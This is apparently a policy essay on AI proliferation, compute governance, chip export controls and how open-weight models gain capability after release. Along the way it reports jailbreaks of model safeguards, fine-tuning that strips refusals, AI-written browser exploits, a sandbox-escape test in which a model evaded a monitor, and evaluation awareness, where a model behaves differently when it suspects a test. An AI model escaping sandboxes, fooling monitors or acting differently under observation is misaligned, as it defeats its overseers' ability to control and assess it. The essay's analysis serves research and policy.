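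The larger benefit comes from using the time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, September 2026) reports that defenders given early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By that month, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic also considers strong at building complete exploits. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The head start had lasted four or five months, though Epoch AI still scores GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, so the lead may not have disappeared completely.

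This is a company's account of its own programme, and finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until a repair reaches the people who use the software. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. If defenders complete their protection at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the developer publishes the weights after τ years, the chance is

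μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates, protection takes about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and λ is 0.95, so a five-month window gives a 55% chance of success. If protection takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), the chance falls to 16%. A longer window helps only up to a point, because adversaries keep looking for substitutes while defenders work.

Browsers are among the quicker products to repair, but even they leave a gap between when a fix becomes public and when users install it. Mozilla, for example, publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before the updated version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could read those fixes, identify the flaws and build an attack that runs when someone opens a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of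 about $1,000 each. Once such a model is public, publishing a fix also helps attackers until users install the update. A delay before the model becomes public is more useful if software makers use it to shorten this gap as well as to find more bugs.

In June, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February but not Mythos Preview, so defenders still had about two months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued prematurely that month that open-weight models had already closed the gap. In October, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures strained the people who respond to attacks (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). That could mean that the head start was too short, or that defenders were finally finding the flaws. Lambert leans towards the second explanation.

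If closed developers stay several months ahead, each new generation of models gives defenders another head start, and these short head starts can add up if defenders keep their access. They help with work that takes weeks, such as fixing a widely used program or changing stolen passwords, but they help much less at a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons can make a lead in AI seem longer than it is. Diplomats had years to negotiate while other countries built their own bombs, because no country was supplying them with finished ones. An AI lead of three to seven months may be long enough to repair a browser, but it is too short to negotiate and ratify most treaties.

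## Does training compute offer a point of control that ideas never had?

Open-weight substitutes appear within months only because some company has enough chips to train them. A government that wants a lead to last longer can therefore try to control who gets the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for this approach, called compute governance. It compares four inputs to AI: data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may direct people. AI chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones.

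### Four properties of AI chips

AI chips are detectable because training a leading model takes so many of them. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The building may cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a large grid connection. Satellite images can show such a site but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. A determined state could also build a data centre underground, so a regulator would need reports from the owners as well.

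Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has them can stop other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which can close a customer's account. A chip busy with one calculation also can't do another at the same time, whereas a million people can use the same algorithm at once.

Computing power is quantifiable too. A regulator can count chips, look up their speed and calculate what a cluster could train. The calculation is the one used earlier for the example model. If training takes C operations, and each of n chips does s useful operations a second, the training time is

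T = C ÷ (n × s)

No such formula can tell a regulator what thirty good researchers will achieve.

The supply chain is also highly concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the advanced chips produced for other companies, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly build its own. Controls can also target AI chips without restricting ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

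They rated each input, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

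These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They support controlling the chips that produce weights much more than they support controlling the weights themselves, which are hard to detect after training.

### Why encryption had no such chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with RSA, the encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Anyone who has read the formula can use it, even with a pencil. If the two secret primes are 3 and 11, their product N is 33. With the exponent e set to 3, the message 4 becomes

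4³ mod 33 = 64 mod 33 = 31

Encrypting real messages requires much larger primes and a computer, but an ordinary computer is enough. The government had no scarce resource to withhold, so it could only try to stop people from sharing the idea.

The basic rule for training a neural network is just as short and public, but someone who knows it still can't produce a leading model without thousands of specialised chips. This difference passes the test set out at the start, because it removes one of the main reasons controls on encryption failed. Training also differs in this way from writing exploits, which takes skill and an ordinary computer.

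Governments have controlled physical inputs before, so the need for compute doesn't separate training from everything they restricted in the past. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some of the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and controls on nuclear weapons have long concentrated on enriched uranium and plutonium.

### Enriching uranium and training a model

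Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training an AI model. Miners dig up uranium ore, and a mill turns it into a powder called yellowcake. An enrichment plant then raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. In AI, a factory turns raw materials into chips, and a data centre uses the chips to train a model, which may or may not be capable enough to be dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and an inspector can measure both.

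Inspectors of enrichment plants pay attention to breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The training time T in the formula above is a rough equivalent for AI. It depends on the number of chips much as breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges.

The researchers point out several flaws in their own comparison. Chips do the processing, so they resemble centrifuges more than uranium. Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable model. Chips also give off no radiation, which makes them harder to find at a port. But chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one supplier, while each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

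Nuclear inspection offers a partial model for checking chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a system in which states declare all their nuclear material and its location, and international inspectors visit to measure it, check plant layouts and install surveillance equipment. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors more power to look beyond declared sites. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

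The lesson for AI is that inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, as well as count those in known data centres, so that they could notice when some went missing. Baker thinks the problems would be manageable if engineers first developed ways to check what chips had done without exposing their users' secrets. That is a large condition, and Baker adds that states currently care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and may not accept the burden.

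The comparison with uranium is weakest once a model has been trained. Sastry and colleagues concede that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights." Someone with a leaked bomb design still needs enriched uranium, but someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need the compute that was used to train them. The success of uranium controls is therefore encouraging evidence about limiting who trains models, but it is little help in judging whether governments can limit who has them.

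### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models deserve attention, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. At the prices in the earlier example, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $139 million, so thresholds at these levels exempt students and most small companies.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about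 critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws allow developers to exceed these thresholds if they meet the requirements.

The models that have come up so far show where the lines fall:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10²³ | No | No |
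| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The worked example | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 is a better model than GPT-4, but it falls below the European training-compute threshold and GPT-4 is above it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which partly solves this problem.

A compute threshold can also miss specialised models, which can be extremely good at one thing with very little computing. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to allow for this. It required reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold catches more of the specialised models that worry biosecurity experts,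 but also more harmless research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from doing so on a large scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says the rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

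The new control still works through the physical chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose parents are based in those countries, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear buyers there will pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned projects.

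"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 chip working on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the useful speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about 11 months to train the example model, compared with 26 days on 10,000 chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the 760 chips about 52 years. The limit leaves Chinese customers with enough chips to run good models, but far too few to train a leading one in a reasonable time.

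The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the classification. The US government can still issue an order about a particular company's models, as it did in June 2026, but its standing rules now cover the chips and no longer list the weights.

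Early reports suggest that the chip rule will slow Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one person familiar with the project said the rule could push the release into 2027.

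The evidence is still thin. It dates from a week after the rule took effect, comes from unnamed people, and is mostly about what companies expect. GLM-5.5 was already late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

If Moonshot is right, the effect on open-weight models' lag could be substantial. The lag grows between releases, so on average it exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on release day. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and every release were two months behind, the average lag would be about five months with releases every six months and eight months with yearly releases. Other developers' releases would reduce both figures.

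### Smuggled and rented chips

Buyers have strong reasons to evade chip controls, and it can be hard to tell whether they have done so, as with Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. US officials say that the company bought servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced and restricted, and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). But Moonshot's own disclosures suggest that it used chips Nvidia designed to comply with export rules and chips from a supplier it doesn't name, according to James (2026), in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*. The Commerce Department is investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

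Both accounts raise problems for the controls. If the officials are right, a company got enough restricted chips to help train one of the best open-weight models. If Moonshot's disclosures are complete, it trained such a model without them. Smuggling breaks existing rules, but those rules largely did not cover renting chips abroad, a gap the November rule now tries to close.

Smuggling chips for one training run is harder than smuggling enough for a few experiments. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill 1,250 servers and need almost 13 megawatts of power. A smuggler could split the shipment among many buyers, but someone would then have to bring the servers together and keep them running for weeks, which gives investigators a chance to find them.

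Controls also encourage a country to make its own chips, as Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024. Huawei now offers clusters that connect 15,488 of its AI chips. But in September 2026 it postponed selling its chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The shortage suggests that foreign controls still limit China's supply of AI chips. If Huawei and its suppliers eventually make enough to meet that demand, the United States will lose most of its influence over AI training in China.

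Distillation can replace some of the chips a rival lacks. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A government that restricts chips but leaves hosted models open to distillation therefore controls only part of what a rival needs.

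### Falling compute needs

A fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as RAND's figures imply, then after one year of progress 760 chips could train a model that performs as well as the example in about four months, and after two years in about six weeks. To keep the training time at 11 months, officials would have to cut the limit to about 270 chips after one year and 95 after two. Faster chips don't weaken the limit in the same way, because it is defined by processing performance, not the number of chips.

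Scarcity may also push developers to find these savings sooner. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, by the company's own comparison, performs as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion because of a new design. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that laboratories in rival countries, such as DeepSeek, are adapting to limits on hardware, though it accepts that the controls have reduced Chinese companies' computing resources.

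Sastry and colleagues reply that gains in efficiency also help the companies with the most chips. Each year it takes less computing to match last year's models, but the leaders use the same savings, and many more chips, to go further. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind the best models without keeping it from any particular ability. That is enough for a government that wants to stay ahead economically or militarily. It is much less useful against a model that helps someone make a virus, because that model stays dangerous after better ones exist. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance may affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it.

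### Training across many sites

A developer could try to avoid attention by spreading a run over many small data centres. The difficulty is that chips working on one model have to keep sharing their corrections to the weights. Suppose the example model's developer updates the weights after every 30 million tokens, which makes 1 million updates, and that each update sends 1 terabyte between sites. A connection of 100 gigabits a second carries a terabyte in 80 seconds, so

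1,000,000 × 80 seconds ≈ 2.5 years

of the run would go on communication alone. If each site could work by itself for 500 updates before sharing its results, the total would fall to less than two days. The sites would drift apart between exchanges, which might make the model worse, and engineers are trying to reduce that loss.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described such training across widely scattered machines as infeasible, but said it could make compute governance much harder. It would hide the size of a training run without reducing the number of chips needed, so a register of chip owners would still help.

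The November rule partly addresses this problem by adding together "linked data centers", sites that share work and data as one system. Data centres owned by unrelated companies might fall outside this definition even if one customer rented space in all of them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how officials add up the totals, so this part of the rule may change.

### More computing at the time of use

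Chip controls and training thresholds differ most in how well they work for reasoning models. A developer can use less compute for training and more for each answer, or run many copies of a small model and pick the best result. A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP may then do what used to require more. Training compute is a poor measure of such a model's abilities because it leaves out the computing done after training.

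This partly strengthens the case for controls on chips. If the hardest tasks need a lot of computing at the time of use, a state without chips is at a disadvantage even if it has excellent weights. Large-scale use also takes large data centres, which a government can find. Chip controls help less against a criminal group that rents chips for a single difficult job. A cloud company would have to recognise that job among thousands of legitimate ones, and it might have to look at its customers' private work to do so.

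Some proposals would build the control into the chip. Engineers could limit how many others a chip can connect to, or give it a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Sastry and colleagues call these ideas highly speculative. An enemy who took over the licensing system could switch off data centres, and a government that ran it would gain much power over its own citizens and companies.

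### What happens when someone publishes the weights

All of these controls affect who can train a model. Sastry and colleagues say that once the weights are public, someone with moderate expertise can bypass the computing barrier, so they want governments to act before powerful weights become widely available.

The November rule does little to stop people from using published weights. A data centre may provide up to 760 chips to Chinese customers without a licence, enough to run 47 copies of the example model at 16 chips each. Officials could lower the limit enough to prevent this, but that would also block a great deal of ordinary business.

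An article on Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, argues that export controls can buy time but can't determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere share and adapt open-weight models. This applies to allies as well as rivals. American chip controls don't prevent Amazon from buying chips, and Amazon publishes the weights of its Ergo model, so a small company in China that could never get enough chips to train Ergo can download it.

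## Why can released weights become more dangerous after release?

A small company that downloads Ergo can make it more capable than the version Amazon published. It can connect the model to new tools, train it further or give it more time on each problem, and then post the improved version for others. Readers of a bomb drawing from 1950 may have learned more physics since, but the drawing still contains only the information it had then.

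What a model can do at a given time depends on several things besides the published file:

ability at time t = F(w + Δw, sₜ, cₜ)

Here w is the released weights, Δw is the change that later fine-tuning makes to them, sₜ is the scaffold, including the prompts and tools, and cₜ is the computing power a user spends on each task. Before release, a developer can measure F(w, s₀, c₀) with the tools and budget it has at the time. Later improvements in tools, training and hardware also benefit people who already have a copy of the weights.

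### Prompts and tools

The cheapest ways to improve a model don't change its weights. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small hosted model, on 3,900 items with and without scaffolds written by AI models. A scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22, where 1 is a perfect score. Scaffolds written by stronger models raised it by up to 0.31.

The same method should work on open-weight models, so a newer, better model can make an older one more useful. The better model could even be a hosted one that refuses dangerous requests, because a request to write a general-purpose scaffold looks harmless. The gains would probably be smaller on real work, which has fewer of the regularities that the best scaffolds exploited in the test questions.

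### Fine-tuning

Z.ai's GLM models show how much a model can improve with more training. The company says post-training alone produced the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 over two months. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its June scores would have underestimated what more training could do with it. But Z.ai has its own data, chips and staff, and few of the people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could have done the same.

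Narrower changes to a model take far fewer resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safeguards. The paper also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. This is probably the clearest case of serious harm from changes that users made after release.

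### More attempts and cheaper hardware

Users can also spend more computing power on each task, by letting the model reason for longer or try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. A model that nearly always failed in its developer's tests could still work for a user who keeps trying and can tell which attempt succeeded. That is much easier to tell with an exploit than with advice on growing a virus.

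A model often fails at the same task in the same way, so repetition helps less than the formula predicts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably alert its owner. On multiple-choice biology questions, running the model many times and taking the most common answer did not help. Longer reasoning has helped more than repetition. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from longer reasoning on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

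As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run the model and each can afford more attempts, although the model's best answer stays the same. The example model with 1 trillion weights costs $768 a day to run on 16 rented chips. If the price of that computing power fell by 30% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the cost would be about $129 a day after five years. A user who kept spending $768 a day could then make about six times as many attempts.

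### Removing safeguards

Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out any filters the developer uses and train the model to stop refusing requests. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on general tests. The published version scored about 0% on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the human experts, who got roughly 20%.

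Much of that jump came from an ability the model already had at release. A developer can account for this by removing the model's refusals and testing the result, but it can't test the model with tools and chips that don't exist yet. Researchers are also trying to make safeguards harder to remove, and some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive.

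### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match.

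For biology, the researchers trained the model on expert questions and taught it to search the web. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges. They compared its biology results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 with its refusals removed. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

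| Biology test | Experts' mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Explaining failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Clearly better |

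SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

Practising on hacking challenges barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. gpt-oss managed its time badly, misused its tools and dropped promising approaches too soon, and the practice did not fix these general weaknesses.

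OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The margin in biology may have been thin. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, described o3 as close to High because it had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at High, so outsiders can't check how near gpt-oss came. By its own count, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR found that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. The review was limited because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 business days.

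The study could not show what an attacker with more money might do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had left out of the original training. They could use only the methods available in 2025, so their result is a worst case only for that year.

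The hacking result may not apply to other models either. Practice at hacking barely improved gpt-oss, probably because OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, but post-training greatly improved GLM in 2026.

Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological capability already available from other open-weight models. They probably overestimated even that small addition, because they did not give the other models the same harmful training. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, a series of small increases can lead to a dangerous model, even though no single release seems to add much. The researchers accept this and say that developers should also consider the total risk.

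### What testers can miss

Testers can miss an ability because they never find the right way to use the model. Suppose they make n attempts at a task and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, by the usual statistical standard, is the one that would produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. Testers with a few weeks might stop there, but at that rate, users who made a million attempts would succeed about 10,000 times. This calculation understates the risk because it assumes that users will only try the approaches the testers tried.

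According to Zhang, the AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out such abilities might soon become difficult or impossible.

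Refusals can also hide an ability from testers. AISI tested whether models could get out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, without alerting a monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. When it tried to leave the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusals were spread evenly across sandboxes, it escaped that one unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there. The 16% figure might be a reasonable guide to a hosted model, but someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

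A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, a problem that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls evaluation awareness. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, for example whether it breaks a rule when nobody seems to be watching. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its developer learns little about how it will behave in use.

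Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come closer to measuring how often the suspicion changed what the model did, which the 96% does not measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

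Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability, unless the model deliberately does badly. Training it to succeed at the task, as Wallace and colleagues did, probably reduces that risk. Anthropic hosts Mythos 5.2, so it can still correct the model if it behaves worse in use than in tests. A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies, so it depends much more on getting the tests right.

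### The 1918 influenza sequence

Long before anyone released model weights, published information could become more dangerous over time. In October 2005 American scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. A team that included researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the sequence to rebuild the virus. A federal advisory board had reviewed the work and supported publication, but the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called it extremely foolish in the *New York Times*.

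The sequence has not changed since, but the price of making DNA to order has fallen from dollars per letter to cents, and many more laboratories can do the work. AI models that help with laboratory problems may enable still more to do it. Weights are therefore not the first kind of information to grow more dangerous after publication.

In 2005 everyone knew which virus the sequence described, but not how many people would ever be able to make it. With model weights, the developer is also unsure what the file itself can do.

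Improvements to a model also spread faster. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better exploits can post the new weights online, and thousands of people can download them the same day. A virologist who has learned to rebuild a virus can't post that skill, and spreading cheaper synthetic DNA took factories, machines and trained staff.

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with known pathogens and refuse dangerous orders. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that AI companies detect and prevent malicious use in a similar way. This could work for a hosted model but not for one running on a private machine.

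These differences matter more for hacking than for making a virus, which still takes DNA, equipment and skill however much the model improves.

### Defences also improve

Defenders can also use the years after release to prepare. A model that could break into 2025 software may fail against 2027 software, once developers have used better models to find and fix the flaws. Similarly, many people today probably have some protection against the 1918 flu virus from catching the related 2009 pandemic strain or being vaccinated against it, and doctors have antiviral drugs that did not exist in 1918.

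Newer models also make a released model less important. The danger that one file adds depends on how much more it can do than the best substitute:

added ability at time t = F(w + Δw, sₜ, cₜ) − ability of the best substitute at time t

Users may have improved gpt-oss-120b since 2025, but an attacker would now do better to download GLM-5.3. The first term in the equation tends to rise after release, but the second usually rises faster, because new models benefit from the same tools and chips and also have better weights. Improvements after release therefore matter most in the months when the model is still among the best available to download. The total danger from all open-weight models can keep growing even as each older model adds less to it.

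Some harms that people feared from earlier releases did not appear. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Years of better tools have not made GPT-2 dangerous, because its weights held little ability for those tools to draw out. No one has publicly linked an attack to the 1918 flu sequence.

GPT-2 is weak evidence about models that can already write exploits. Quiet misuse of open weights would also be hard to detect. gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and no company could see what all its users did with it. But openness also helps defenders. Outside researchers used DeepSeek's R1 to study the safety of a model close to the state of the art more freely than they could have with a hosted one.

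Whether defenders keep up depends largely on how quickly a protection reaches the people who need it. An email provider can update its fraud filter for every customer in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Software updates also can't undo the harm to a child whose face appears in a fabricated abuse image.

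## Can access to a model be withdrawn in a way that knowledge cannot?

A hosted AI model runs on the provider's machines, and customers use it without holding the weights, so the provider can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. An email provider can update its fraud filter quickly for the same reason.

Governments that guarded earlier secrets could rarely let someone use a secret and later withdraw access to it. A physicist can't use the principle of the hydrogen bomb in a design without learning it, and no official can make the physicist forget it. Weapon drawings and source code are similar, since the user needs a copy and may keep it.

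The closest precedent is probably satellite navigation. Anyone with a receiver can use American GPS, but the United States controls the satellites, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Europe later built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on an American service. In a smaller example from online software, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

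Withdrawing access to a model only prevents future use. Customers keep every answer they have already received, including any working exploit and any text they saved to train a rival model. Losing access therefore matters a lot to someone attacking a network, which may take an agent thousands of requests, but very little to someone who needed a single dangerous fact and already has it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

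On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who find and repair software flaws. Only a host can offer these two levels of access, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

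Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any "foreign person" could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

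The government's reasons came out gradually. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get past its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its defences.

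According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

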